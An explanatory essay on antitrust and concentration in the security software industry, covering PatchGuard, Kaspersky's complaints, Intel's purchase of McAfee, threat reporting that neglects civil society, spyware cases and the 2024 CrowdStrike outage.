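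The kernel problem was harder to fix than the warnings. About a week later, McAfee complained that Microsoft had not yet kept its promise about the kernel, CDRinfo reported. Microsoft published draft interfaces in December 2006, according to *Draft Kernel Patch Protection API Published* (Cherry, 2007). Vista went on general sale in January 2007, but the final interfaces would come only with its first service pack, which Redmond Channel Partner expected in early 2008 (*Security Changes Coming in Vista SP1*, 2007). McAfee told eWeek that customers with 64-bit Vista would not be able to use most of McAfee's technology, including its intrusion prevention system, until then.

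Microsoft seems to have sincerely intended PatchGuard as a security measure, but it also let Microsoft decide which kinds of protection other companies could build, and when. The same rule applied to all products, but Microsoft had an advantage over its competitors because it wrote the rule and its security developers could ask colleagues for a new interface. The delay probably did limited damage, because most people still used 32-bit Windows, which did not have PatchGuard. The argument over who should have access to the kernel resumed after a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed Windows computers around the world in 2024.

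### Kaspersky's complaint

Ten years after the kernel dispute, the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab complained mainly about defaults. Russia's competition authority began investigating in November 2016, and Kaspersky took its case to the European Commission and the German cartel office in June 2017.

In *Antitrust*, Kaspersky's founder set out the European case. Home users of Windows 10 could not remove Defender or turn it off completely. When people upgraded to Windows 10, the installer sometimes classed their antivirus program as incompatible, deleted its drivers and switched on Defender. The only notice stayed on the screen for a few seconds, and the disabled program remained in the list of installed software, so users might think it was still working. For the first three days after a subscription ran out, Kaspersky could not use its own messages to suggest renewal and had to rely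 on Windows notifications, which many people ignore.

The compatibility problem came partly from short deadlines. Microsoft judged all antivirus products by the same criteria, which Kaspersky accepted as fair. But Kaspersky thought vendors needed two months to make their products work with the final version of each Windows update, and Microsoft had lately been giving them about two weeks. Microsoft's own antivirus team presumably didn't have to wait for another company to send it the final version. A short deadline can therefore favour the platform owner's product even when the same rules apply to every vendor.

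Microsoft executive Rob Lefferts explained the disappearing programs by saying that Windows temporarily disabled parts of a small number of outdated antivirus programs during an update, then asked the customer to install a new version (ITPro, *Kaspersky drops antitrust complaints against Microsoft*, 2017). This was a reasonable precaution because an incompatible antivirus program could crash the updated system, but it doesn't explain why Windows gave so little warning.

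Kaspersky also cited laboratory tests in which Defender caught fewer threats than Kaspersky's products did. It argued that the difference between 98 and 90 percent detection is bigger than it looks, because the weaker program misses five times as many threats. The arithmetic is right, but Kaspersky chose which tests to cite. A customer can also know that a free product is worse and still sensibly decline to pay for a better one, as in the example of the invented firm.

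Microsoft's *Evolving our Windows approach to AV, thanks to partner feedback* (2017) announced four changes on August 9, 2017. Antivirus vendors would get more help with compatibility before each major update and more time with the final version. They could use their own messages to ask customers to renew. When a subscription expired, the Windows warning would stay on screen until the user renewed or chose Defender or another product. Kaspersky dropped its complaints in Russia and Europe the next day, according to The Register's *Kaspersky drops antivirus antitrust complaints against Microsoft* (2017).

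Kaspersky won much of what it wanted on timing and notices. But in November 2016 it had also asked the authorities to make Microsoft get users' explicit approval whenever it enabled Defender, according to Bekker (2016). None of the four changes went that far or let home users remove Defender. Because the dispute ended in a settlement, it produced no European ruling on whether Microsoft could lawfully build an antivirus program into Windows in this way. The changes also helped every antivirus vendor, including those that could not have afforded to bring the complaint.

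### Intel and McAfee

Kaspersky complained about things that had already happened, but in the Intel case the European Commission had to judge in advance what a buyer might do. In August 2010, Intel agreed to buy McAfee, by then the second-largest maker of security software for PCs and other devices, after Symantec. Intel made 80 to 90 percent of the world's x86 processors, the kind in nearly all PCs. The two companies did not compete with each other, but the merger raised the worry that Intel would use its strength in processors to push other companies out of security.

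For each possible tactic, the Commission asked whether Intel could use it, whether Intel would gain from it, and how it would affect the market.

The first tactic was to give McAfee better technical information than its rivals. Security software works closer to the processor than most programs do, and its makers need to know what new processors can do. Intel could document certain instructions only for McAfee, or tell McAfee about them earlier. McAfee might have an advantage even if Intel kept no secrets. One of Intel's competitors pointed out that McAfee's programmers would gain a great deal just from good access to Intel's performance engineers.

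Intel replied that outsiders would discover any hidden instruction, and that new processors spread too slowly to give McAfee a lasting lead. Most of the companies that answered the Commission disagreed. Working out an undocumented instruction could take months or years, and Intel might change it in the next processor. Intel also said it had every reason to help all software run well on its chips. That had been true before the deal, but afterward Intel would make money when a customer left Symantec for McAfee. Intel's chief executive, Paul Otellini, had weakened this argument in December 2010, when he told investors that Intel would make sure "the best possible solution is Intel on Intel or Intel on McAfee".

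The second tactic was to build McAfee's software into the processor or the chips around it. Even if other companies had all the technical information, a built-in program that nobody could remove might interfere with their software. The Commission heard that this could also create a monoculture like the one Dan Geer had warned about, with a single program for every attacker to study. But hardware support could also improve encryption. According to one of McAfee's competitors, McAfee's chief executive had claimed that it would make encryption 50 to 100 times better than with software alone.

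The third tactic was a discount for PC makers that took Intel's processors and McAfee's software together. Intel's economists calculated that this could affect only the 5 to 10 percent of new PCs that were consumer machines with Intel processors and would otherwise come with a trial version from a McAfee competitor. Since at most 5 percent of trials led to a paid subscription, less than 1 percent of security software sales would move to McAfee in a year. But Intel would lose money on the discount if PC makers moved even 1 percent of its hardware sales to a competitor.

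The Commission thought this understated the effect. Security vendors that sold through PC makers earned 10 to 20 percent of their revenue that way, much of it from renewals in later years. But only Symantec, McAfee and Trend Micro sold much through PC makers, and the loss would build up slowly as people replaced their computers. The Commission concluded that discounts alone did not raise serious doubts about the deal, though they could make the other two tactics worse.

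That conclusion would do little to reassure the specialist in the invented example. Intel risked losing a very profitable sale, because a PC maker that disliked its package could buy some processors from AMD. A suite vendor doesn't face that risk when it adds a free tool, because the addition gives customers no reason to leave.

The evidence against Intel had limits. Many of the most worrying statements came from McAfee's competitors, and some questions received only about a dozen answers. In this short first review, the Commission also had to decide only whether the deal raised serious doubts, not to prove that Intel would do any of these things.

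### What Intel promised

Intel's first offer, on January 5, 2011, promised technical information to all security vendors but left out any technology that Intel developed together with McAfee. That was exactly what competitors feared. They objected, and Intel removed the exception. The Commission approved the deal on January 26 with a revised set of commitments:

- Intel would give security vendors the information they needed to use new processor features as its own security products did. They would get it a year before the processor went on sale and would pay no royalties.
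- At least ten full-time engineers would help vendors other than Microsoft and McAfee, though Intel could charge for this.
- If security software built into Intel's chips interfered with another vendor's product, Intel would disclose how to switch its own off.
- Intel would not design its chips to slow down other vendors' security software, nor design McAfee's software to run worse on other companies' processors.

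The commitment on other companies' processors protected AMD and its customers only against deliberate harm. Intel did not have to make McAfee's software use AMD's special features, and it could let performance on AMD's processors suffer if a real improvement made that unavoidable. The Commission rejected requests for more protection because McAfee did not dominate its market. The commitments covered PCs and servers but not phones or tablets.

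Companies that sold security software had the right to information, but Intel could require them to keep the information confidential. Academics who wanted to study the security of a new processor gained nothing from this. The remedy preserved competition between vendors, a narrower aim than keeping the technology open to independent research.

A monitoring trustee, paid by Intel but approved by the European Commission, would oversee the commitments. The Commission approved Olli-Pekka Kallasvuo, a former chief executive of Nokia, for the role on March 29, 2011 (*Monitoring Trustee in Case COMP/M.5984*). A vendor with a complaint would first go to Intel and the trustee. If that failed, it could take Intel to arbitration in London, with a provisional ruling within a month and a final one normally within six. Once the vendor had shown a plausible case, Intel would have to disprove it. This mattered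 because a small company could hardly prove what Intel's engineers had told McAfee's. The speed mattered too, since some companies had told the Commission that competition cases usually end too late to restore a market.

The commitments lasted five years. Some vendors had asked for longer, but the Commission considered that enough because the market changed quickly. Intel completed the purchase in February 2011, and the commitments expired on January 26, 2016. In April 2017 Intel sold a majority of McAfee to the investment firm TPG, and McAfee became a separate company again.

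It is unclear whether anyone has assessed how well the remedy worked. The trustee reported on disputes to the Commission every year, but the commitments did not require anyone to publish those reports. Intel's decision to sell McAfee suggests that owning both businesses was less valuable than the two companies had hoped in 2010. The commitments may have removed the advantage competitors feared, or that advantage may never have been very large. Even if there were no disputes, that would not show that the remedy worked, because the Commission had found that outsiders would struggle to detect special treatment for McAfee.

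## Threats outside the paying market, 2009–2018

Intel's commitments protected McAfee's competitors and, through them, the customers who bought security software. But some people under attack can't afford any. In the decade to 2018, many security firms published research on hackers but wrote little about attacks on civil society (activists, journalists, charities and similar groups outside government and business).

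On October 1, 2018, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported finding signs of Pegasus on the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident living in Canada. Pegasus is spyware, a program that secretly gives an outsider access to a device. Its Israeli maker, NSO Group, sells it only to government agencies. Abdulaziz had been using WhatsApp to plan a campaign against the Saudi crown prince with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Saudi agents murdered Khashoggi in Istanbul the day after the report. Nobody has established whether the surveillance influenced the decision to kill him. *A tale of two cybers*, by Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, opens with this case and examines which threats security firms report publicly and which they omit.

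### What 700 threat reports covered

Security firms publish free reports on hacking campaigns largely to sell protection services and more detailed subscriber reports. Customers can't easily measure how well a firm would protect them, so a clever analysis of a dramatic break-in works as an advertisement. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay drew on public statements, earlier research and an interview with one industry researcher, and concluded that firms prefer to report campaigns with a new technique, an important victim and a well-known attacker. Attacks on civil society usually lack at least two of these, because cheap methods work against poorly defended groups and the victims have little money to spend on security.

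To test this, the researchers collected all the public reports on targeted attacks they could find from 2009 to 2018. Security firms published 629 of these, and independent research centres published 71. They coded how prominently each report discussed civil society, where the victims were and which government, if any, it blamed.

Their first hypothesis was that firms underreport threats to civil society. They would accept it if only a small share of commercial reports discussed such threats and reject it if a majority did. Eighty-two reports, or 13 percent, discussed them. Civil society was the main focus of 22 and a secondary focus of 30, and the other 30 mentioned it only in passing. As a second measure, the researchers counted reports that tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets. They found eight, only two of which mentioned civil society.

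The 13 percent figure is weak evidence on its own, because nobody knows what share of all attacks hit civil society. The spyware figure is stronger. Citizen Lab found servers that controlled such spyware in 12 countries in 2012 and in 51 by 2018, and documented attacks on civil society in 22 of them.

The second hypothesis was that reporting favours victims in the richer countries of the Global North. Apart from three cases in Egypt, commercial reports described no attacks on civil society in Africa or South America. The much smaller set of independent reports described twelve cases in Africa and six in Latin America. However, China had the most cases in commercial reports, with 25. The researchers attributed this to firms' interest in America's rivals, which is plausible but means they needed their third hypothesis to explain an exception to the second.

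The third hypothesis was that firms concentrate on attackers their customers already fear. Commercial reports blamed a government for attacking civil society in 40 cases, and in 35 of them they named China, Russia or Iran. Independent reports blamed those three in six cases and seven other governments, including those of Mexico, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia, in eleven. None of the seven appeared in the commercial reports.

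Money may not be the only reason for this pattern. In *The rise of responsible behavior* (2025), Yoffe, Matania and Sommer found that Western firms' reports on Western hacking groups became fewer and less detailed between 2010 and 2022, and that geopolitics increasingly influenced what the firms published. Giving charities bigger security budgets would not remove that bias.

### APT28 and the Tibetan activists

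The clearest example of the neglect concerns APT28, a hacking group that American prosecutors have linked to Russian military intelligence. Citizen Lab found circumstantial evidence that APT28 was behind a campaign in which hackers stole the emails of David Satter, a journalist critical of the Kremlin, and leaked them with false material added. Civil society made up 21 percent of the campaign's targets, just behind governments at 24 percent. In an APT28 campaign that the security firm SecureWorks studied in 2016, civil society's share was 36 percent.

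Of the 57 commercial reports on APT28, only 15 mentioned civil society, and two made it a priority. Most general descriptions of a group should mention victims who make up a fifth or a third of its targets. Some reports may have covered only a single break-in or piece of malicious code, so not every omission shows neglect. But FireEye's 2014 report, the first commercial one on APT28, highlighted the group's attacks on journalists, so later writers had reason to look for them.

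A less famous attacker ran two campaigns against Tibetan activists. The first cost only about $1,000, by Citizen Lab's estimate, and no security firm reported it. Six months after Citizen Lab reported it, the security firm Recorded Future published a thorough report on the same attacker, which by then was using more sophisticated methods.

The other campaign came from a group called Tropic Trooper, the subject of five commercial reports. None mentioned civil society, even though one quoted Citizen Lab's research on the group. Another, from Trend Micro, listed a web address containing "tibetnews" among the technical evidence but did not discuss it. This is the best sign that firms sometimes had the evidence and left it out. However, the analysts may have missed what the address meant, and the researchers admit they have no conclusive proof of deliberate selection.

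### What the study could not settle

Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay concede that the independent centres also have a selection bias, since they look for attacks on civil society. The 71 reports therefore show that firms missed real attacks, but not what an unbiased sample would look like. The researchers also say their count could have refuted their theory but could not rule out other explanations, and they had no data that would establish cause. Deibert directs Citizen Lab, whose work supplied part of the comparison, so he was not a disinterested judge of it.

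The study is also limited to free reports. Firms may have told subscribers more, though that would not have helped a charity without a subscription.

Firms may also have missed many attacks because they didn't monitor the computers involved. In May 2024 the American cybersecurity agency, CISA (2024), published advice for civil society with agencies from five other countries. It explained that these groups have little access to the products large organisations use and are missing from much of the data that firms and governments use to measure threats. This explanation is less damning than deliberate omission, but in both cases whether an attack is reported depends on whether the victim can pay for security.

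Civil society was a common target in the data that large vendors did have. CISA cites Microsoft's finding that charities and think tanks were the second-biggest target for state-backed hackers in 2023, after the information technology sector.

### Why sellers pass over some large threats

Protecting customers against a serious threat can be a poor business, as an example with invented numbers shows. The customer bears the whole loss from Threat A but only 1 percent of the loss from Threat B, which is much rarer and more destructive.

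| | Threat A | Threat B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in a year | 10% | 0.01% |
| Total loss if it happens | $2 million | $10 billion |
| Customer's part of the loss | $2 million | $100 million |
| Society's expected loss per year | $200,000 | $1 million |
| Most the customer would pay per year for full protection | $200,000 | $10,000 |

Each expected loss is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. Threat B costs society five times as much as Threat A on average, but the customer would pay only a twentieth as much to prevent it. If protection against either threat cost $50,000 a year to supply, a seller could make money by protecting against A and would ignore B.

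A cautious customer might pay more than its expected loss, as people do for insurance, but only to avoid its own part of the damage. Many customers would pay less. A company worth $20 million can't lose $100 million, so protection against Threat B would be worth only $2,000 a year to its owners.

Threat B is also so rare that buyers could hardly tell a good product from a useless one. Among 1,000 unprotected customers, Threat A would strike about 100 times a year and Threat B about once in ten years. A seller could therefore advertise a perfect record against Threat B for most of a decade simply because no attacks had occurred.

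Civil society is outside the paying market for a different reason. A dissident suffers the harm himself, and may die, but has little money to prevent it. Maschmeyer (2018), in *Eliminating a Blind Spot*, adds that the harm is hard to express in dollars because it is usually arrests, persecution of relatives and lost trust within a community. Some AI problems, such as the misuse of models for mass harm, look more like Threat B.

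Once a firm publishes a threat report, everyone can use it for free, so even readers with money can leave others to pay for it. Firms will therefore publish less than readers would like unless publishing benefits them indirectly, such as by bringing in new customers.

The neglect of civil society is not evidence against takeovers, because it can happen without them. The firms behind the 629 reports competed with one another, and competition may even have narrowed their attention, since many of them wanted to impress the same governments and large companies. Blaming a takeover would require evidence that a firm did more for civil society victims before it was sold than afterward, and Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay did not make that comparison.

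### What a takeover could add or remove

A takeover could make a neglected threat worth working on by spreading the cost of research over more customers. Suppose protection against Threat B requires $5 million of research a year, however many customers use it, and costs almost nothing more to supply. A startup with 100 customers could charge them at most $1 million a year in total, so it would not do the research. A large vendor with 1,000 customers could charge up to $10 million and make a profit.

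But those 1,000 customers would also pay up to $200 million for protection against Threat A. If the vendor could hire enough engineers, it would probably work on both threats. If engineers were scarce, it would assign them to Threat A first, including those who came from the startup. Having more customers also doesn't help victims when the customers bear none of the loss, because none of them would pay to prevent it.

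A takeover could also remove a source of information that nobody else has. *The CTI Echo Chamber* (Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,723 public threat reports from 1,626 sources, mostly security firms but also government agencies and news outlets. For a typical attacker among the 100 that appeared most often, the most informative source covered less than 30 percent of what all the sources together had reported. Covering nearly all of it took about 14 sources.

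Paid research seems to overlap little too. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of two leading vendors' paid services. Even for attackers both vendors tracked, the technical clues the two services supplied overlapped by only 2.5 to 4 percent.

If a buyer closed a startup's research group, other firms would probably not have all the same information. Most closures might still matter little, since 88 percent of the sources in *The CTI Echo Chamber* covered only a few attackers, countries and industries. The loss would be greatest when a small group specialised in victims that nobody else watched. Some of the apparent lack of overlap between firms' information may also come from their using different names for the same attacker. Suarez-Roman and colleagues could only partly correct for this.

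They can't tell from their data whether takeovers have caused such losses, because they counted a firm's reports under its new owner when that owner had absorbed its research. Arbor Networks' reports, for example, count as Netscout's.

### Unpaid work by large vendors

Large vendors do some work for people who will never pay them. In 2014 Google started Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, including products from Google's competitors. The team normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. An activist with no security budget then gets the same fix as a bank. Google benefits too, because its own users rely on other companies' software. In 2021 Project Zero analysed a Pegasus attack from a sample shared by Citizen Lab, which knew the victims. Google had the money to employ the specialists needed for the analysis.

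Free protection for charities and campaigns also depends on scale. Cloudflare, which shields websites from attacks, has protected journalists and nonprofits for free since 2014 through Project Galileo. It already runs the network, so each additional small website costs it little. Nonprofits need the protection because attempts to overwhelm their websites made up 17 percent of the traffic to them in the third quarter of 2023, according to Cloudflare figures in CISA's advice. Microsoft's AccountGuard has given political campaigns and nonprofits free warnings about state-backed hackers since 2018, but only if they already use Microsoft's office software.

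A startup's tool could reach many more vulnerable people if its buyer added it to a programme like these. But the buyer could end the programme at any time, and charities would have little power to object. The buyer could also neglect the programme, as happened to Bugtraq when its owners reorganised. Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft started these programmes themselves, so the programmes are evidence of what large companies can do rather than of what happens after a takeover.

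Google's purchase of the security firm Mandiant in 2022 comes closer to a test. Google later combined Mandiant's analysts with its own researchers on state-backed hacking and spyware, and the joint group still publishes its findings. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days (flaws that attackers used before a fix was available) in 2025. For the first time, the group attributed more of them to commercial spyware vendors than to traditional state espionage groups. Of the 42 it could link to a type of attacker, spyware vendors definitely or probably used 18, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026).

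Google's takeover of Mandiant evidently did not end public research on spyware. But Google was already investigating spyware before it bought Mandiant, so the purchase can't be the only reason for this research. Google also has a commercial reason to study attacks on phones and browsers, because it makes Android and Chrome. A count of flaws doesn't show how many activists were among the victims. Google has sometimes indicated the number of targets. In December 2025, it published research on Intellexa, the company behind the Predator spyware. Google warned that Predator had targeted several hundred accounts, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google warns that "several hundred accounts" have been allegedly targeted* (2025).

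### Spyware investigations in 2026

Spyware was still a threat to civil society in 2026, and its victims depended on both large companies and independent researchers. Apple warned at least 14 people in Serbia, including student activists and an opposition member of parliament, that someone had targeted them with spyware. The SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, collected the cases. Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) confirmed that one student's iPhone had contained Pegasus between December 2025 and January 2026. The infection arrived through Apple's messaging service without the student having to click anything.

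Apple could warn people who had no idea they were targets, and its updates blocked the attack. Independent researchers examined the phone and published the result with the student's consent. In October 2026, Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* reported that Pegasus had also infected a device belonging to the rector of the University of Belgrade, who supported the students. NSO Group maintains that its spyware is for use against terrorism and crime, and that the company stops any abuse it discovers (Starks, 2026, *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists*).

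Starks also reported that Amnesty International found a different program, NoviSpy, on two devices. Amnesty believes the Serbian authorities install it while holding the owners. Better network protection would not prevent that kind of attack, and the victims need someone they trust to examine their phones afterwards.

Large vendors offer some free help to people who suspect spyware. CISA's 2024 advice lists an email address at Cisco, alongside the helplines of Amnesty and the digital rights group Access Now. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay welcomed such services but doubted that they could outweigh the industry's commercial priorities.

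Independent researchers are especially useful when an attack runs through a large company's own business. Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* (2026) showed that online advertisements had infected devices at the news network Al Jazeera with spyware from the company Candiru. Each time someone opens a page with targeted advertising, an automated auction sends information about that person's device to possible advertisers. According to Citizen Lab, the Israeli company Discover-Tech used this system to profile millions of people and help spyware companies infect the people they chose. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Israeli ad-tech firm enables spyware targeting* (2026) reports that the attackers targeted at least 45 Al Jazeera devices.

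Google hosts such auctions. Its security researchers have done much to expose spyware, but fully investigating this method could require them to criticise a business that earns Google money. Researchers at a startup would face the same conflict if an advertising company bought it.

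## Savings, shared failures and product tests under large security suites, 2018–2025

When companies choose a security product, they are more likely to consider how many products their staff can manage than what its maker's researchers might prefer not to investigate. Someone has to install each extra tool, learn it, answer its alerts and renew its contract. A suite reduces that work, which in a company with three security employees may determine whether anyone reads the alerts.

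### The case for suites

A suite can also catch attacks that separate products miss. Suppose an attacker emails a false invoice to an employee, uses her stolen password to log in from an unusual place, and then runs an administrator's program on her laptop. The email filter, the login system and the laptop's security software each record one slightly odd event.

Combining security products can reduce false alarms without missing more break-ins. In a hypothetical company with 10,000 employees, three products each detect a different kind of odd event. On an ordinary day, each kind happens to 1 percent of employees, while a real break-in has a 50 percent chance of producing each kind. Any one product alone raises 100 false alarms a day and catches half of the break-ins. A system that sees all three kinds, and raises an alarm only when at least two happen to the same person, also catches half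 of the break-ins but raises only about three false alarms a day. The real gain would be smaller, because innocent events also occur together, for example when an employee travels.

The three products can work this way under separate owners, as long as they exchange data in a form that all of them can read. A suite vendor can tell its own engineers to arrange that, whereas separate vendors have to agree on a format and stick to it. The benefit of shared data is therefore a reason to make products interoperable, and it justifies takeovers only where separate vendors won't cooperate.

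A suite also gives a customer one contract to negotiate and one company to call when something breaks. The smallest firms may get protection for the first time, as with the free tool described earlier.

Independent evidence that suites reduce break-ins is hard to find. Vendors publish surveys in which customers with suites report better results, but companies able to reorganise their security around one suite may already be better run. The best-known public tests, by the American nonprofit MITRE, measure how products respond to a simulated attack. They don't compare a company that uses one suite with a similar company that uses ten specialist tools. It is easy to believe without a study that suites save work, and they plausibly improve security too, but nobody seems to have measured the security improvement well.

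### Broadcom, Symantec and Carbon Black

Suites also save vendors money, and the vendor's owner decides how to use the savings. In 2019 Broadcom, a chip company that had started to buy mature software businesses, agreed to pay $10.7 billion for Symantec's business products and the Symantec name. Broadcom told investors that it expected to save more than $1 billion a year within twelve months of the purchase. The business had yearly sales of a little over $2 billion, so savings that large could hardly come from merging offices alone. Broadcom also planned to focus on the world's largest companies, which left little room for small customers.

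Broadcom's takeover had a mixed effect on research. The Bugtraq mailing list stopped carrying new posts while Broadcom was selling SecurityFocus to Accenture. But Symantec's threat researchers kept publishing reports on hacking groups after the takeover, which suggests that the company saw some value in the work. Without figures on staff, support times or research spending before and after the takeover, it is impossible to say how much Symantec's customers lost.

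In 2019, VMware bought Carbon Black, which made software to detect attacks on computers. Broadcom then bought VMware in 2023, mainly for its other products. Broadcom first planned to sell Carbon Black, but kept it and merged it with Symantec in 2024. Even if a startup's founders choose a buyer who promises to invest in their research, they have no control over who later buys that company.

### The argument against monoculture

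When a company moves to one suite, all its computers come to depend on the same software. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues made the classic argument against this uniformity in *CyberInsecurity* (2003). They were writing about Windows but thought the argument would apply to any company as dominant as Microsoft.

They started from the fact that electricity, aviation, banking and emergency services all depend on networked computers. They thought only two kinds of computer attack could threaten a whole society. One targets something unique and indispensable, such as the system that handles emergency calls. These targets are few, so a government can find them and pay to guard them. The other is a cascade, in which an attack spreads from machine to machine. It spreads fastest when the machines are alike, because whatever works on one also works on the next. Spare machines protect against random faults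 but not against a cascade, since they have the same flaw, so they saw using different kinds of software as the only protection.

Geer and colleagues explained why customers would not diversify on their own. Microsoft had built its applications so tightly into Windows that people could not easily replace one part, and they needed the same programs as everyone they exchanged files with. This integration also made the software more complex and therefore less secure. Windows had four to six times as much code as competing systems. Assuming that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code, Geer and colleagues expected Windows to have 15 to 35 times as many flaws. This estimate is the weakest step in their argument because it relies on a rule of thumb instead of a count of actual flaws.

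The proposed remedies would require Microsoft to publish how the main parts of Windows and Office connect to other software, and would bar any operating system from running on more than half of the computers in a critical industry or in government.

The main reply was that diversity costs money. Dave Aucsmith, who worked for Microsoft, made this argument in Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003). He wrote that an airline standardises its fleet to make it cheaper to buy, run and maintain, rather than buying as many types of aircraft as possible in case a design defect grounds one type.

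Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors, later accepted much of the criticism. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he pointed out that two computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, settings and updates. This helps explain why the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. He also thought that one system run by experts is safer than two run by people who know neither well. Running two systems also adds little diversity and gives an attacker two sets of flaws to choose from.

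Uniform systems are easier to patch and monitor, but this only improves security if companies do both. Although Florian Weimer preferred to spend money on a uniform system rather than on diversifying, he complained on the Full Disclosure list in September 2003 that most companies with uniform systems took no countermeasures. The Slammer worm, one of the examples in *CyberInsecurity*, spread through a flaw for which a patch had existed for six months.

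Both sides are partly right, because using more than one vendor makes some failures rarer and others more common. Suppose each security vendor independently has a 2 percent chance in a year of releasing an update that disables every computer it protects. A hospital with one vendor has a 2 percent chance of losing all its computers. If it gives half of them to a second vendor, the chance of losing all of them falls to 0.04 percent (0.02 × 0.02), but the chance of losing exactly half is 3.92 percent. The average number of computers lost stays the same. The second vendor is worth having if the hospital can treat patients with half its computers but not with none. It is a worse idea against a thief who needs only one way in, because a flaw in either vendor's product could provide it.

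### The outage of July 2024

The failure that most closely matched Geer's warning started in a security product and involved no attacker. CrowdStrike's Falcon installs a program called a sensor on each of a customer's computers, and on Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel. New attacks appear faster than CrowdStrike can release new sensor versions, so the company also sends out small files of detection rules, which the sensor reads as data.

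CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. A type of rule introduced that February had 21 fields to compare with activity on the computer, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed the mismatch because every rule in the tests and early releases had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never looked for the missing value.

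On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required its sensor to check a 21st input value. The company's checking program approved the rule because it expected 21 values, but the sensor's list held only 20. The sensor read memory past the end of the list and crashed, and because it was running in the kernel, Windows crashed too. Microsoft's certification programme had tested the sensor, but only with the rule files that existed at the time.

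A check on the length of the list would have prevented the crash, and a gradual release would have contained it, but CrowdStrike sent the file to everyone at once. The file was available for 78 minutes, according to the times in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that it crashed 8.5 million computers. If CrowdStrike had begun with 1 percent of those computers and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed. CrowdStrike has since added the missing check, staged its releases and let customers decide when and where they receive new rules.

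The outage weakened the argument that uniform systems are easier to patch. CrowdStrike withdrew the file quickly, but a computer that kept crashing could not download the correction, so someone had to repair each machine by hand. About 99 percent of the sensors were back online after ten days. A spare Windows server was no help if it had received the same file, as Geer and colleagues had said about spares.

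Different software did help. Computers with Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and kept working even if they ran Falcon, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage*. Schneier's preferred solution, looking after the common system properly, would probably still have been cheaper here than adding a second one, because nobody had to buy anything to release the file in stages.

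### Losses and concentration

The 8.5 million computers were less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Microsoft said the disruption was wide because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated the direct losses from the CrowdStrike outage for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. The outage hit 125 of them, including all six airlines on the list. Health care companies lost the most, at $1.9 billion, and the airlines lost about $860 million. Insurance would probably cover no more than 10 to 20 percent of the total. The figures are rough because Parametrix published them five days after the outage, and the company sells insurance against this kind of failure. The outage also weakens Aucsmith's comparison with airlines, since a defect in shared software did stop thousands of flights.

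The best measurements concern American hospitals. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) used a system they already had for detecting ransomware attacks, which repeatedly checked whether hospitals' online services responded. On the day of the outage, they detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. They examined 1,098 of the affected services by hand and found that 239 dealt directly with patients, including those for viewing scans and health records and monitoring unborn babies.

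Some of those services would have failed on any day. One type of connection to patient records normally had about six recorded failures a day, but it had 128 on July 19. Tully and colleagues could not see inside the hospitals, so they don't know how often staff found a way around a failure, and they did not measure harm to patients. The study also covered only hospitals that used records software from one company, Epic. It is still much better evidence than anecdotes, because the researchers were already collecting the data before July 19.

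These numbers are more useful than market shares for judging how concentrated the security industry is. One vendor's mistake disrupted a quarter of the largest American companies, even though buyers had plenty of choice. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE’s stresstest?* (2025) reports that thirty vendors entered MITRE's test of products like Falcon in 2022. CrowdStrike could easily have stayed under a market-share limit that counted computers, as Geer's did. A better measure would count the hospitals, banks and airlines that can't work when a product fails.

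None of this shows that takeovers cause outages. CrowdStrike developed Falcon itself, and an independent specialist with equally important customers could have made the same mistake. But a takeover can change how many computers a mistake affects. A faulty update to a startup's tool affects perhaps 200 customers. If a large vendor builds the tool into a sensor on millions of computers, the fault can reach all of them. The buyer may also test more carefully than the startup did, though CrowdStrike's size did not guarantee careful testing.

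CrowdStrike's shareholders accused it of hiding poor testing, but a federal judge dismissed their case because they had not plausibly shown that the company misled them (Insurance Journal, *CrowdStrike Defeats Shareholder Lawsuit Over Huge Software Outage*, 2026). In April 2026 shareholders also dropped a related suit against executives and directors (Bloomberg Law, *CrowdStrike Shareholders Drop Board Suit Over Massive IT Outage*, 2026). Both cases were about what investors knew, so neither determined who should pay when an outage disrupts a hospital for a day.

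### Moving security products out of the Windows kernel

The outage gave Microsoft a much stronger reason to restrict access to the kernel than it had in 2006, when Symantec and McAfee fought PatchGuard. A security program that runs outside the kernel, in user mode, can usually crash without crashing Windows. Four months after the outage, Microsoft started the Windows Resiliency Initiative. It also said it would require security vendors to release their updates gradually, Geller reported in Cybersecurity Dive.

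In June 2025, Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced that in July selected security vendors would get a private preview of a new platform for building products that run outside the kernel. Using it was optional at that stage. The platform became generally available on Windows 11 on November 17, 2026. Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) describes it as reducing reliance on kernel components, not as replacing them. Within a week of the release, Cimpanu (2026) reported in *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* that the move had begun.

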